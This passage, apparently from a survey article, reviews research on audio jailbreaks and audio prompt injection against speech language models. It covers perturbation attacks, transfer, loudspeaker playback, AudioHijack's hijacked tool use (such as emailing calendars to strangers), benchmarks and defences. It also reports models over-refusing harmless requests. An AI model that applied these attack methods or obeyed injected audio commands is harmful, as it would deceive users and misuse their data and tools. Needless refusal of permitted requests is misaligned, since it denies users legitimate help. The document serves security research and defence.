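Jailbreaking the model was thus compatible here with preserving its understanding of speech. If a perturbation garbles the request, the model may answer a different question, and the attack fails even without a refusal. An attacker allowed to alter every band could still leave most of them unchanged, so the lower success rate for all bands reflects what this search found, not the best possible attack.

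Across four open models, Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 88.5 per cent, with the average word error rate rising from 6.3 to 10.5 per cent. Qwen2.5-Omni fits their argument less well, because selecting fewer bands was less effective on it. They altered all the bands instead, and its word error rate rose from 6.3 to 16.0 per cent. They also calculated the perturbation on the spectrogram, not the waveform. An attacker who can supply only a sound file has to find a waveform that produces the altered spectrogram, and this conversion might weaken the effect.

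### Altering sound and text together

In experiments by Krishnan and colleagues, perturbing a recording alone was consistently less effective than adding a computed string of text, even though a recording has many values to adjust. They typed the harmful request and computed either a string of text to follow it, a perturbation for an accompanying recording, or both. The text string alone succeeded on 90.9 per cent of requests on Qwen2-Audio and 59 per cent on Qwen2.5-Omni.

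Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the speech encoder dampens the perturbation. They also limited the two attacks very differently, keeping changes to the sound small enough that it stayed similar to the original but allowing the text to be conspicuous nonsense. The comparison therefore doesn't show that audio attacks would remain weaker than text attacks if the attacker could use any noise.

Calculating the text and the sound together gave the best results. Krishnan and colleagues calculated the attacks using eight requests, tested them on 480 others, and report success rates 1.5 to 20 times those for one medium alone. A twentyfold increase is possible only if the original rate is 5 per cent or less. On Qwen2-Audio, no combination could have improved on the best text string by more than a tenth. The increase is more informative for Gemma 3N, where text alone reached only 3.0 per cent and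 sound alone had little effect, but the two together broke refusals more often.

To see how the text and sound interact, the researchers removed one or the other from finished attacks on Qwen2.5-Omni and compared the model's internal representations. In the most successful setting, a simple classifier could distinguish no attack, text alone, sound alone and both together with 99 per cent accuracy. They infer that text and sound exploit partly separate weaknesses. The improvement on Gemma 3N is better evidence for this than the classifier result, which is weak support because different inputs normally produce different internal representations whether or not they exploit different weaknesses.

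The text and the sound do not have to be calculated at the same time. Calculating the text first and then the sound took between a sixth and a quarter of the computing time needed to calculate them together, but the success rate was about 10 percentage points lower on average. The difference largely disappeared with longer text and sound.

### Do effective perturbations contain hidden speech?

Gupta and colleagues claim that the most effective perturbations contain toxic first-person speech that human listeners do not recognise as speech. They passed their sounds to Whisper, whose encoder SALMONN also uses, and to a sound classifier. As the calculation went on, Whisper returned hostile sentences, many beginning with "I", and the classifier began to label some of the noise as speech. Jumps in the success rate sometimes coincided with especially unpleasant transcripts.

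The choice of target answers may also explain the hostile transcripts. The researchers calculated the sounds to make SALMONN produce 66 derogatory sentences. If this calculation pushes the encoder's output towards words related to those sentences, hostile transcripts would be expected even if not every jailbreak needs hostile speech. An experiment with polite but forbidden target answers would help separate the two explanations.

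Whisper's transcripts are also uncertain evidence of what SALMONN detects, because SALMONN's language model receives vectors from Whisper's encoder rather than the transcript that Whisper's decoder writes. Whisper can also produce words when nobody has spoken. In the same study, it transcribed a silent recording as "you" throughout the calculation.

Some of the study's own results count against the claim. Perturbations kept within strict limits left the transcript correct but still succeeded 7 to 40 per cent of the time. The piece of music worked best after the longest calculation tested, by which point the transcript had become the innocuous "I'm thinking about it". Wang and colleagues provide further evidence from another model, Qwen2-Audio, where their perturbation raised the success rate to 92 per cent but hardly affected the transcription of ordinary speech.

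Hidden speech may therefore be one way to break refusals, especially when the attacker wants abusive answers and sets no limit on the noise, but attacks can work without it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that inconspicuous sounds can work and warn against relying on transcripts to detect them. Having a text-to-speech voice read the hostile transcripts aloud to SALMONN would test their explanation more directly. If the plain readings worked as well as the perturbations, the words could account for the effect.

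### Small open models as evidence

A successful white-box attack proves that at least one sound can break the refusals of a particular set of weights, but a failed attack does not rule out such a sound, because a better calculation may find one later. When Fang and colleagues ran AdvWave against Qwen2.5-Omni, it had a success rate of 4 per cent, while their own attack reached 65 per cent on the same recordings. White-box success rates are therefore best read as lower limits on what an attacker with full access could achieve.

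Weak safety training explains some of the high success rates but not all of them. LLaMA-Omni complied with about half of the spoken requests when no attack was applied, so an attack had fewer refusals to overcome. Qwen3-Omni complied with none, yet the attack by Fang and colleagues succeeded on 87 per cent. Qwen3-Omni has 30 billion parameters and was the largest of the three models they tested, but one large model is not enough to establish a trend with size, and developers of commercial models seldom publish their models' sizes.

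These results may look more reliable than they would be in use, because Fang and colleagues and Krishnan and colleagues both had their models choose the most likely token every time, whereas many services choose partly at random. Ma, Qian and colleagues found that one sound silenced 98.5 per cent of answers from the Granite-Speech model when it chose tokens this way, but only 46 per cent when the software compared several possible continuations before choosing. Jailbreaks may respond differently, but the silencing results show that an attack's success can depend heavily on a setting outside the model's weights.

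Someone running an open model on their own computer has little use for a sound computed to jailbreak it, because they can retrain the model not to refuse. The attack is more useful against another organisation's voice service built on the same model. The attacker can compute the sound on a private copy and submit it to the service, without needing it to work on different weights. The sound may still fail if the organisation has retrained the model, added its own instructions or put a filter in front of it. Attacks on closed models or through loudspeakers face further obstacles.

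## From open models to commercial products and real rooms

To succeed outside the laboratory, an audio jailbreak may have to get past unknown safeguards and still work on a different model, when played through a loudspeaker in a room, and alongside a question the attacker did not expect. Researchers have tested each of these obstacles, but rarely together.

### A different model

An attacker with a model's weights changes each value in the recording in the direction that its gradient *g*ⱼ favours. On another model, with gradient *h*ⱼ, the same changes of size *ε* alter the quantity the attacker wants to minimise by about

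−*ε* Σ *h*ⱼ · sign(*g*ⱼ)

Suppose all the gradients are equally large. If the two models' gradients always have the same sign, all 80,000 terms for a five-second recording help the attacker. If the signs are unrelated, the terms mostly cancel, leaving a random remainder of about √80,000, or 283 terms, which is as likely to hurt the attack as to help it. If the signs match for only 51 per cent of the values, the helpful terms outnumber the harmful ones by 1,600. This simplified calculation suggests why a shared audio encoder should help an attack transfer, since the two models then process the sound identically until it reaches the language model.

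Chen, Song and colleagues computed jailbreak sounds for 50 harmful requests on each of eight open models, then sent them to the other seven and to two models that use discrete audio tokens. A request counted as a success if any of ten tries worked. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The 100 per cent was for sounds computed on Qwen-Audio and sent to SALMONN, but it probably rests on three requests. The researchers excluded every request that a model answered without an attack, and all of SALMONN's rates are multiples of a third, which suggests that only three requests remained.

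Qwen2-Audio is a better test because its figures imply that all 50 requests remained. Sounds computed on Qwen2-Audio succeeded on 90 per cent of requests, while sounds from other models never succeeded on more than 4 per cent. Chen, Song and colleagues suggest that its private training data makes it different from the other models. Mini-Omni was easier to attack, with success rates of 35 to 58 per cent within ten tries, though only 11 to 20 per cent of individual tries worked.

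### Safeguards the attacker cannot see

A commercial service may surround its model with hidden instructions and filters, so an attacker who gets a refusal does not know what to change next.

When Chen, Song and colleagues sent their jailbreak sounds to OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio, none of the harmful requests succeeded. The researchers credit OpenAI's safety training and filters. Poor transfer could also explain much of the result, since Qwen2-Audio, an open model, resisted sounds developed on other models almost as well.

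They had more success when they added a sound after somebody else's ordinary question. The sound worked on 13 to 34 per cent of questions within ten tries, depending on which open model they had used to compute it. An attempt counted as a success if GPT-4o-Audio began its answer with one fixed, rude refusal to help. This attack is an audio prompt injection and produced no dangerous information, so these percentages do not measure how often GPT-4o-Audio answered harmful requests.

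The added sound also contained a spoken command to give that refusal, so GPT-4o-Audio may sometimes have obeyed a stranger's audible voice, with the perturbation contributing little. Chen, Song and colleagues mention in their defence tests that some of their sounds worked without any perturbation. Playing GPT-4o-Audio the same command without the perturbation would show how much the perturbation adds.

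Their claim to have bypassed the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 also depends on the rude refusal, because the classifier flagged none of those answers. When the attacker controlled the whole request and obtained forbidden answers, the classifier flagged 94 to 100 per cent of them. It also flagged at least half of the answers from failed attacks, some of which only repeated the request. A harm filter that lets a useless answer through is working roughly as intended, so a product needs a different check for injections.

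### A loudspeaker and a room

Sound from a loudspeaker reaches a microphone directly and also after bouncing off walls and furniture. If *s* is the sound played, the microphone picks up approximately

*y*(*t*) = Σₖ *r*ₖ *s*(*t* − *k*) + noise

The numbers *r*ₖ, called the room impulse response, give the strength of the sound that arrives *k* steps late. A reflection that travels 3.4 metres farther than the direct sound arrives about 10 milliseconds later, or 160 values at 16,000 values per second. People can still understand speech with such echoes, but a perturbation depends on a much more exact pattern of values than speech does.

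In tests by Chen, Song and colleagues, the spoken fictional stories from 2024 worked about as well through a loudspeaker as from a file. The computed attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues never worked through a loudspeaker. Chen, Song and colleagues made their own sounds more robust by simulating echoes from many rooms when computing them. When they left the echoes out, a sound added after a user's question never worked, even with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

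The best-known playback figures are for one model, Qwen-Audio, in one room measuring 10 by 4 metres, with noise from an air conditioner, a clock, traffic and people talking outside. A smart speaker played the sounds and an iPhone recorded them. The success rate was 88 per cent at 2 metres for an attacker who controls the whole request. To test an attacker who can only add sound, the researchers used a second loudspeaker in place of the user and put both loudspeakers 1 metre from the phone. The success rate was 70 per cent with the loudspeakers on the same side of the phone and 100 per cent with them on opposite sides. All three figures count an attack as successful if at least one of ten tries worked. For the added sound, success again meant getting the model to give the rude refusal.

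Chen, Song and colleagues also moved the loudspeakers farther away, keeping them on opposite sides, and tested added sounds on all eight open models.

| Distance from the phone | Individual tries that worked | Questions on which any of ten tries worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 66–84% | 94–100% |
| 2 metres | 40–68% | 40–92% |
| 3 metres | 22–44% | 30–70% |

The middle column is the relevant one for a stranger who may get only one chance. On Qwen-Audio at 3 metres, 22 per cent of tries worked. If every try had the same independent chance, at least one of ten tries would work 92 per cent of the time, but the measured figure was 30 per cent. The sound must therefore have worked on most tries for some questions and on none for others, so success depended largely on what the user had asked.

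The figures are also oddly regular. For six of the eight models, the rate for individual tries fell by exactly 16 percentage points between 1 and 2 metres and exactly 24 between 2 and 3 metres. Models with different encoders and partly random answers would not normally match so closely. The paper does not explain this, and an independent replication would be useful.

These experiments tested the effect of the air and the room, but not a complete voice assistant, which may suppress noise or subtract the sound of its own loudspeaker before the audio reaches the model. The researchers used undisguised sounds for playback. In their separate survey of 30 people, listeners judged 83 per cent of the undisguised jailbreak sounds harmful. Disguised versions fooled most listeners, but the playback experiments did not include them.

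*Sirens' Whisper*, a paper from the USENIX Security conference, describes an attack that uses ordinary devices to play spoken jailbreak prompts through the air in a form people cannot hear. It reports "strong black-box effectiveness" on commercial and open models. Because the hidden signal carries whole spoken prompts, the attack does not need a perturbation computed from the target's weights. If the results hold on other devices and in other rooms, the attack is a more serious threat to commercial products than playing computed perturbations aloud.

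### A user whose words the attacker does not know

A language model's answer depends on everything it has received, including the user's question. In the Qwen-Audio tests by Chen, Song and colleagues, a sound computed with a single question almost never worked with other questions. When they computed it with several questions, it worked with at least 73 per cent of new questions. Gaps of up to a tenth of a second between the question and the added sound made almost no difference.

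To find out why some attacks fail on unfamiliar instructions, Chen, Wang and colleagues examined the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. The instruction received most of the attention when an attack failed, and the altered sound received most of it when an attack succeeded. On Mistral's Voxtral-Mini, sounds computed for one instruction worked on others in 18 to 65 per cent of trials. Computing the sounds with many instructions raised every rate to at least 77 per cent, and also optimising them to receive more attention added another 1 to 14 percentage points.

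### AudioHijack

Chen, Wang and colleagues presented their method, AudioHijack, in May 2026 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. The attacker alters a recording that a user later submits, but cannot see or change the user's instruction.

The attacker tries to make the assistant do one of six things: claim that it cannot hear the recording, refuse a harmless request, state something false, give the user a malicious link, adopt a strange persona, or misuse a tool, for example by sending calendar entries to a stranger. This is audio prompt injection because the user is the victim and has asked for nothing forbidden.

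The researchers chose ten target answers for the five misbehaviours that need no tools. They tested each on 13 open models with 100 instructions they had not used in the calculation, for a total of 13,000 trials. They kept the models' default randomness, and three language models judged the responses. Average success rates were 84 to 94 per cent, depending on the misbehaviour.

The widely quoted range of 79 to 96 per cent comes from combining these results with the tests of tool misuse, which covered only three of the 13 models. Both ends of the range are success rates averaged over those three models. The rate was 96 per cent for the easiest task, a web search, and 79 per cent for the hardest, which required the assistant to read a calendar and then email its contents. Rates on SpeechGPT were well below the range, at 15 to 42 per cent.

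In models with discrete audio tokens, choosing a token normally blocks the gradient, so Chen, Wang and colleagues replaced that choice with a smooth approximation while computing the sound. This worked well on GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio but less well on SpeechGPT. The researchers attribute SpeechGPT's resistance to its small vocabulary of 1,000 audio tokens, compared with more than 16,300 in the other two, which they say leaves the attacker fewer ways to adjust the input. A small vocabulary is an unattractive defence, though, because it also discards detail that the model might need to understand speech.

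Most of these tests used clips much shorter than a podcast or a meeting. Chen, Wang and colleagues hid a short altered passage in longer recordings and tried to make Gemma-3n, the smallest model, respond that it could not hear the audio. The success rate fell from 97 per cent for one-minute recordings to 58 per cent for ten-minute ones, but recovered to 89 per cent with a longer altered passage.

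### Tests on Microsoft and Mistral services

Chen, Wang and colleagues then sent sounds to three hosted models, one on Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI. The table shows how often each misbehaviour occurred.

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft, Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral, Voxtral-Mini | Mistral, Voxtral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims not to hear the recording | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses a harmless request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
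| States something false | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Gives a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

For Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini, the researchers had computed the sounds on downloadable versions of the same models, so they were mainly testing whether hosting changes anything. Most of the attacks still worked. Voxtral-Small was a stricter test of transfer. The researchers used sounds computed on Voxtral-Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a different and smaller language model. The average success rate across the six misbehaviours was 45 per cent, compared with 72 per cent on the hosted Voxtral-Mini. The rate fell most for the malicious link, probably because one wrong character makes a link useless.

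All these rates come from trials that had already succeeded on the open model, 50 for each misbehaviour, so sounds chosen without that check would probably have done worse. The researchers also supplied the tool definitions themselves and sent the files directly through the companies' programming interfaces. The tool misuse they emphasise succeeded in 41 to 65 per cent of the selected trials, which is very high for an action such as emailing someone's calendar to a stranger, but lower than their phrase "reliably manipulate" suggests.

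### Why a hijacked answer is easier than a forbidden one

AudioHijack, like most computed jailbreaks, works by making a chosen opening of the answer very likely. It is good evidence that one sound can control that opening on many models, whatever the user says. Controlling the opening is enough to make a model complain that the recording is empty, but for a jailbreak the model must then supply forbidden details.

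Even in these tests, some models partly recovered after the opening of their replies. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that VITA-Audio and LLaMA-Omni were more likely than the other models to go on to correct the false statement. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user to confirm before it sent the email, which helped lower the attack's success rate on the calendar task to 59 per cent. Similarly, sounds computed on the same eight open models could make GPT-4o-Audio refuse rudely but never made it answer a harmful request.

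Audio jailbreaks can work on commercial products. Repeated sampling, which needs no computed perturbation, and text jailbreaks read aloud both succeeded against GPT-4o's voice interface. The evidence against transfer concerns sounds computed on one model and sent to another.

Models also differ in how they handle other people's speech. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, Hou, He and colleagues compared five models under four kinds of injection attack and found large differences. Safety training against harmful requests therefore may not predict how well a model ignores a stranger's instructions.

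### Press accounts and the companies' replies

Infobae's *Asistentes de voz y chatbots pueden ser manipulados con sonidos invisibles* (2026) reports a result of 79 to 96 per cent for the 13 open models but omits SpeechGPT's much lower figures. It adds that attacks developed on open platforms transfer easily to commercial systems. That fits some results for the hosted Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini, but not the 14 per cent for malicious links on Voxtral-Small, and the study included no closed models. In AI Nexus Daily's *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, the study's lead author, Meng Chen, says closed models such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic are much harder to attack. Chen adds that such models often use open components, including audio encoders, and that the team is investigating those.

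Chen, Wang and colleagues did not test the scenario imagined by the technology news site Futurism, in which a podcast playing in the background hijacks a smart speaker or phone. Their experiments did not include loudspeaker playback or complete devices, and they list real devices as future work. They also ran no listening test and relied on computed measures of sound quality, although Futurism calls the altered audio "completely undetectable to the human ear". They designed the alteration to resemble a natural acoustic effect, then compared the altered recording with a version of the original that already had that effect. The measures therefore do not count the effect itself, which a listener who knew the original might notice.

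The researchers notified Microsoft and Mistral before publication. In a statement to IEEE Spectrum, quoted by Futurism, Microsoft thanked them and said the study tested "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It said that developers often build models into applications and can use Microsoft's tools to add further layers of protection. Mistral did not reply to IEEE Spectrum.

Microsoft describes the tests accurately, but its reply gives customers little to act on. It includes no success rate from Microsoft's own testing and does not identify a layer that would have stopped these sounds. It also leaves much of the work to application developers, who may know less about audio attacks than Microsoft does. Developers are in the best position to publish what outsiders cannot easily measure, such as how often, with every filter on, the same harmful requests succeed when typed and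 when spoken, and how many harmless spoken requests the product refuses.

### Misuse outside research

Success in the laboratory does not mean that criminals use these attacks. In an undated University of Richmond article, computer scientist Doug Szajda describes attempts to trick commercial voice systems as still mainly proofs of concept. He is referring to voice systems in general, many of which only recognise commands. New products could also quickly make his remark out of date.

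Misuse would also be hard to count from public reports. Someone who jailbreaks a model for their own purposes has no reason to report it. If an attack makes an assistant respond that a recording is empty, the victim will probably blame a bad file or a software fault. An unauthorised email leaves a clearer trace, but someone would have to keep and examine the audio to link the email to an altered recording. Companies that run voice services may hold that audio and the matching tool records, so they could look for such cases more effectively than outside researchers.

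## What common benchmarks show about attacks and defences

A published success rate depends on the requests the researchers sent, the judge they used, the number of tries they allowed and the models they tested. Papers differ on all four, so nobody can rank attacks by comparing percentages from separate papers.

Models are just as hard to rank. Four of them appear in three large benchmarks: JALMBench (Peng and colleagues), the benchmark in *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), and AJailBench, introduced in *Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The table gives success rates for unaltered recordings.

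| Model | JALMBench | Jailbreak-AudioBench, explicit questions | AJailBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 20.7% | 14.1% | 94.5% |
| SALMONN | 38.6% | 31.3% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.3% | 16.8% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 3.3% | 0.7% | 19.0% |

SALMONN looks like the least safe of the four in the first two benchmarks and the safest in AJailBench. AJailBench consists of text jailbreaks read aloud, while the other two columns come from plain harmful questions. AJailBench also counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase, such as "Sorry, I can't", as a successful attack, whereas the other two use a language model to decide whether the answer is harmful.

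Song and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether each answer broke a safety policy, and it found violations in 57.7 per cent of SALMONN's answers. At least 44 per cent of the answers must therefore have broken the policy despite containing a refusal phrase, and a search for refusal phrases counts them all as safe. That minimum falls to 22 per cent if the correct success rate is 35.6 per cent, which is listed for SALMONN in another table of the same preprint with no explanation of the difference.

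The number of tries can distort a comparison even within one benchmark. In JALMBench, rewriting requests as persuasion succeeds 90.4 per cent of the time, and a well-known role-play template 42.3 per cent. But the persuasion attack gets 40 versions of each request and the template gets one, so the figures don't show which would do better with equal tries.

### Three benchmarks

JALMBench has the widest range of attacks. It tests 246 requests in plain form, with four text jailbreaks read aloud, and with four attacks made for audio. GPT-4o scores each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and 4 or 5 counts as a success. In a check of 180 answers, people agreed closely with these verdicts, and only 1.7 per cent were false alarms. Across twelve models, plain requests succeeded 21.5 per cent of the time in speech and 17.0 per cent in text. The strongest attack, the black-box form of *AdvWave*, succeeded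 96.2 per cent of the time. It uses a language model to rewrite the request for up to 30 rounds.

The columns for two of the other attacks may be swapped in the benchmark's table of defences. The table gives averages of 54.2 per cent for repeated sampling and 88.9 per cent for an attack that splits the request between text and sound. But in their discussion of speed, Peng and colleagues list repeated sampling among the attacks that exceed 60 per cent and the split attack among those that reach about 40 per cent.

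Peng and colleagues also conclude that models with discrete audio tokens are the most promising route to safety. They compare three models closely. LLaMA-Omni, which uses continuous vectors, had an attack success rate of 9.6 per cent for typed requests and 58.9 per cent for spoken ones. GLM-4-Voice, which uses discrete tokens, had nearly equal rates of 18.7 and 19.5 per cent. But Qwen2-Audio also uses continuous vectors, and its rates were lower and closer together, at 6.9 and 7.3 per cent. With so few models, the differences could easily come from how each developer trained its model.

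AJailBench is narrower and tests whether jailbreaks that already work as text still work as speech. Song and colleagues collected jailbreaks from research papers, online forums and automatic tools, and kept only those that had got past ChatGPT. This left 1,495 prompts in ten categories, including fraud, privacy and physical harm. They used text-to-speech software to voice these in 118 voices with British, American, Australian and Indian accents. The conference version, *Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), has the same number of prompts and categories.

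Song and colleagues tested seven models and describe the results for text and audio as highly consistent, but attack success rates differ by 10 to 18 percentage points on the four models with results in both forms. Speech attacks succeeded more often than text attacks on LLaMA-Omni, but less often on Qwen2-Audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. This broadly fits the finding of Chen, Song and colleagues that text jailbreaks become less effective when a program reads them aloud.

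A second part of AJailBench contains altered recordings. An automatic search combined seven kinds of change to the sound, within limits meant to keep the words understandable, to find versions that drew answers least like a refusal. The table compares the original recordings with the altered ones.

| Model | No refusal phrase, original | No refusal phrase, altered | Judged violation, original | Judged violation, altered |
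|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 35.6% | 43.3% | 57.7% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 49.1% | 52.6% | 66.4% | 53.7% |
| DiVA | 58.0% | 67.4% | 58.0% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.1% | 73.7% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 31.4% | 35.0% | 24.9% |

Song and colleagues conclude that small changes in sound make models significantly less safe. All five models did worse on the refusal-phrase measure but better on the judge's verdicts on policy violations. The search was designed to avoid answers that look like refusals, so a drop in refusal phrases is expected. The answers also became less relevant to the request on all five models, which suggests that some of the altered recordings did more to disrupt the model's understanding of the request than to make it comply. However, the average harmfulness score rose slightly on four of the models, which counts somewhat against this interpretation.

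Jailbreak-AudioBench is the best of the three for testing single changes to a voice or recording. Cheng and colleagues took questions from four text collections and sorted them into 2,497 that are openly harmful and 2,203 whose harm is only implied. They made 20 altered versions of each recording by changing its loudness, speed, pitch, background noise, accent or emotion. They report 157,782 recordings, but the parts they list add up to 159,783. Each recording gets one try. An attack counts as successful only if Llama Guard 3 classifies the answer as harmful and the answer is more than 50 words long. The length rule excludes answers that agree to help but provide nothing further.

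The alterations affected the models very differently. For openly harmful questions, background noise raised the attack success rate on the larger SALMONN model from 31.3 to as much as 59.9 per cent. On SpeechGPT, Qwen2-Audio and BLSP, most alterations made no difference or lowered the rate. On GPT-4o-Audio, none raised the rate by more than 1.7 percentage points, though Cheng and colleagues tested that model on a smaller sample to save money.

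In the three models whose internals the researchers examined, the audio encoder's output grouped recordings by type of alteration rather than by what the speaker said. In Qwen2-Audio, the later layers of the language model brought the altered recordings back together with the originals, so the alteration mattered less by the time the model answered. This is a plausible explanation for Qwen2-Audio's resistance to these alterations, but it rests on two-dimensional plots of a few models, and the researchers did not test whether changing those layers affected safety.

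Attacks also succeeded more often here when the attacker had more tries. When Cheng and colleagues combined the alterations and let an attacker try 32 combinations on each of a small set of questions, the success rate rose from 13.3 to 48.8 per cent on Qwen2-Audio and from 0.7 to 8.4 per cent on GPT-4o-Audio. Qwen2-Audio therefore resists most single alterations but is vulnerable to an attacker who can try many combinations.

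### Ten models under the same attacks

Feng and colleagues removed several of these differences by running every attack on the same ten open models, with the same 100 harmful requests and the same judge, an open language model built for safety decisions. They also sent 100 harmless requests to measure the benign refusal rate. The models received only audio. Four graduate students checked samples of the judge's verdicts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the judge was 0.86 for harmful answers and 0.81 for refusals.

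Three of the attacks reword the request before a program reads it aloud. The "literal" attack includes an explicit instruction to the model to ignore its rules, narrative framing puts the request into a role-play, and content dilution surrounds it with harmless tasks. The other two attacks are shortened forms of the repeated sampling from 2024 and try 20 versions of each request. One varies the voice and language, and the other alters a finished recording.

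| Attack | Success rate | Seconds per request | Average seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 7.1% | 3.3 | 47 |
| Literal | 17.6% | 10.7 | 61 |
| Narrative framing | 37.6% | 11.9 | 32 |
| Content dilution | 16.5% | 11.2 | 68 |
| Varied voices, 20 tries | 45.8% | 74.8 | 163 |
| Altered recordings, 20 tries | 22.3% | 58.5 | 262 |

Varying the voice gave the highest success rate, but Feng and colleagues also chose the language at random from ten, and only 283 of the 2,000 recordings were in English. Translation changed the wording, and a model may have had less safety training in some languages. The 22.3 per cent rate for altered recordings is a better measure of the effect of sound alone, because those recordings kept the same English words.

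The models chose the most likely token at every step, so the same recording sent 20 times would normally have produced the same answer each time. The gain from repeated sampling in this experiment must therefore come from differences between the recordings.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Narrative framing succeeded 5 per cent of the time on Audio Flamingo 3 and 86 per cent on Voxtral-Small. Altered recordings were more successful on Audio Flamingo 3, at 62 per cent, than on Voxtral-Small, at 40 per cent. On Qwen3-Omni, narrative framing succeeded 45 per cent of the time and altered recordings 1 per cent. A developer who tested only one kind of attack could badly misjudge how vulnerable a model is.

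A model can also have a low attack success rate because it refuses too much. The smaller MOSS-Audio model had the lowest average success rate of the ten, at 5.3 per cent, but it refused 56 per cent of the harmless requests. Voxtral-Small had the highest, at 54.0 per cent, and refused 1 per cent of the harmless requests.

### The time an attack takes

The last column of the table comes from a simple division:

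average time per success = time per request / success rate

Dividing the time per attempt by the success rate gives the expected time to obtain a forbidden answer. This is about 32 seconds for narrative framing (11.9 / 0.376) and about 163 seconds for varied voices (74.8 / 0.458), so narrative framing is about five times as fast despite its lower success rate. Plain requests come second at 47 seconds, because they need so little preparation that each failure adds little time.

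This calculation suits an attacker who has a long list of requests and doesn't care which ones work. If an attacker wants one particular answer and narrative framing fails, waiting another 20 seconds won't help, and they will have to try another story or method. The higher success rate of varied voices may then be worth the extra time.

The average also mixes models that behave very differently. If each request took the same time on every model, narrative framing would take about 14 seconds per successful attack on Voxtral-Small and nearly four minutes on Audio Flamingo 3.

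Much of the time is spent preparing recordings, which an attacker can reuse on several models. Once the recordings are made, the time per success falls to about 69 seconds for varied voices and 18 seconds for narrative framing. An attacker could also save time by making the versions one at a time and stopping at the first that works. But the times don't include the work of designing the attack, and a commercial service might limit the number of requests or block the account. Feng and colleagues measured the times on their own graphics cards, so they would differ on other hardware.

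JALMBench also reports timings, which show a similar pattern. Attacks that succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time typically needed at least 100 seconds per request, while some that reached about 40 per cent took around 10 seconds. Peng and colleagues call the slower attacks impractical in the real world, but that seems too reassuring, since a person who wants dangerous instructions can presumably wait two minutes.

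### Guards on the input

An input guard is a separate program that checks a recording before the language model receives it. Feng and colleagues tested VoiceShield, a classifier built on the speech recogniser Whisper. If VoiceShield classifies the recording as malicious, the system returns a fixed refusal without running the language model. The check takes 0.14 seconds.

They also tested a defensive prompt, a written instruction to answer harmless requests normally and refuse harmful ones. The table shows the success rates with each defence, and the last row shows how much less useful the model becomes for people with harmless requests.

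| | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Literal | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Narrative framing | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Content dilution | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Varied voices, 20 tries | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Altered recordings, 20 tries | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Average of the six rows | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| **Benign refusal rate** | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

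Feng and colleagues' "attack" averages also include plain requests. Averaged over the five actual attacks, the rates are 28.0 per cent without a defence, 19.0 per cent with VoiceShield and 7.7 per cent with the prompt.

VoiceShield stopped almost every literal attack, probably because a spoken demand to ignore the rules is easy to recognise. It stopped only about 8 per cent of the content-dilution attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The rise in benign refusals means that it also blocked about 16 per cent of the harmless requests that the models would otherwise have answered. A guard that blocked the same share of harmless requests by rejecting recordings at random would have stopped more of the content-dilution attacks.

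Repeated sampling is difficult for any guard to defend against, because the guard has to stop every version that would work. If 20 versions would each get a forbidden answer and the guard has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing each one, at least one gets through 64 per cent of the time. VoiceShield may also have performed poorly on the many recordings in languages other than English, though it stopped very few of the altered English recordings too.

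Differences of one or two percentage points in the results for single models are not meaningful. With VoiceShield in place, the success rate of varied voices rose from 59 to 61 per cent on the larger MOSS-Audio model, and a few other results rose by one or two points. VoiceShield only blocks requests, so it cannot have made the attacks more successful. The models or the judge must have given slightly different results from one run to the next.

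Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, describe a more elaborate guard with two parts that run side by side. One classifies the sound itself, looking for things such as gunshots, a child's voice or the voice of a celebrity. The other transcribes the speech and has a small language model classify the transcript. Each part gives scores between 0 and 1, and written rules combine them:

apply the rule if *s*ₖ ≥ *τ*ₖ for every sound cue *k* in it, and *c*ₗ ≥ *τ*ₗ for every content risk *l* in it

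Here *s* is a sound score, *c* is a content score and each *τ* is a threshold. For example, a rule might block misinformation only when the speaker sounds like a public figure. The developer can change the rule without retraining either part. The sound classifier covers risks that a transcript filter would miss.

AudioGuard classified 87.1 per cent of recordings correctly across seven test sets, against 74.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 acting as a guard. AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per recording and Gemini 3 took 3.2, though Gemini 3's time includes sending the recording to Google and getting an answer back. Mixing background noise into the speech recordings lowered AudioGuard's accuracy on them from 83.2 to 79.3 per cent.

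Much of AudioGuard's lead comes from recognising speakers. On the benchmark's speech recordings, a result counted as correct only if it identified both the kind of speaker and the content category, and AudioGuard scored 83.2 per cent to Gemini 3's 35.7. When only the safety of the words counted, AudioGuard scored 93.6 per cent and Gemini 3 scored 93.4. On recordings from Jailbreak-AudioBench, AudioGuard's text classifier was 89.5 per cent accurate and Gemini 3 was 90.2 per cent accurate. Both correctly classified every recording made with *AdvWave*, an attack that two of AudioGuard's three authors had helped to create.

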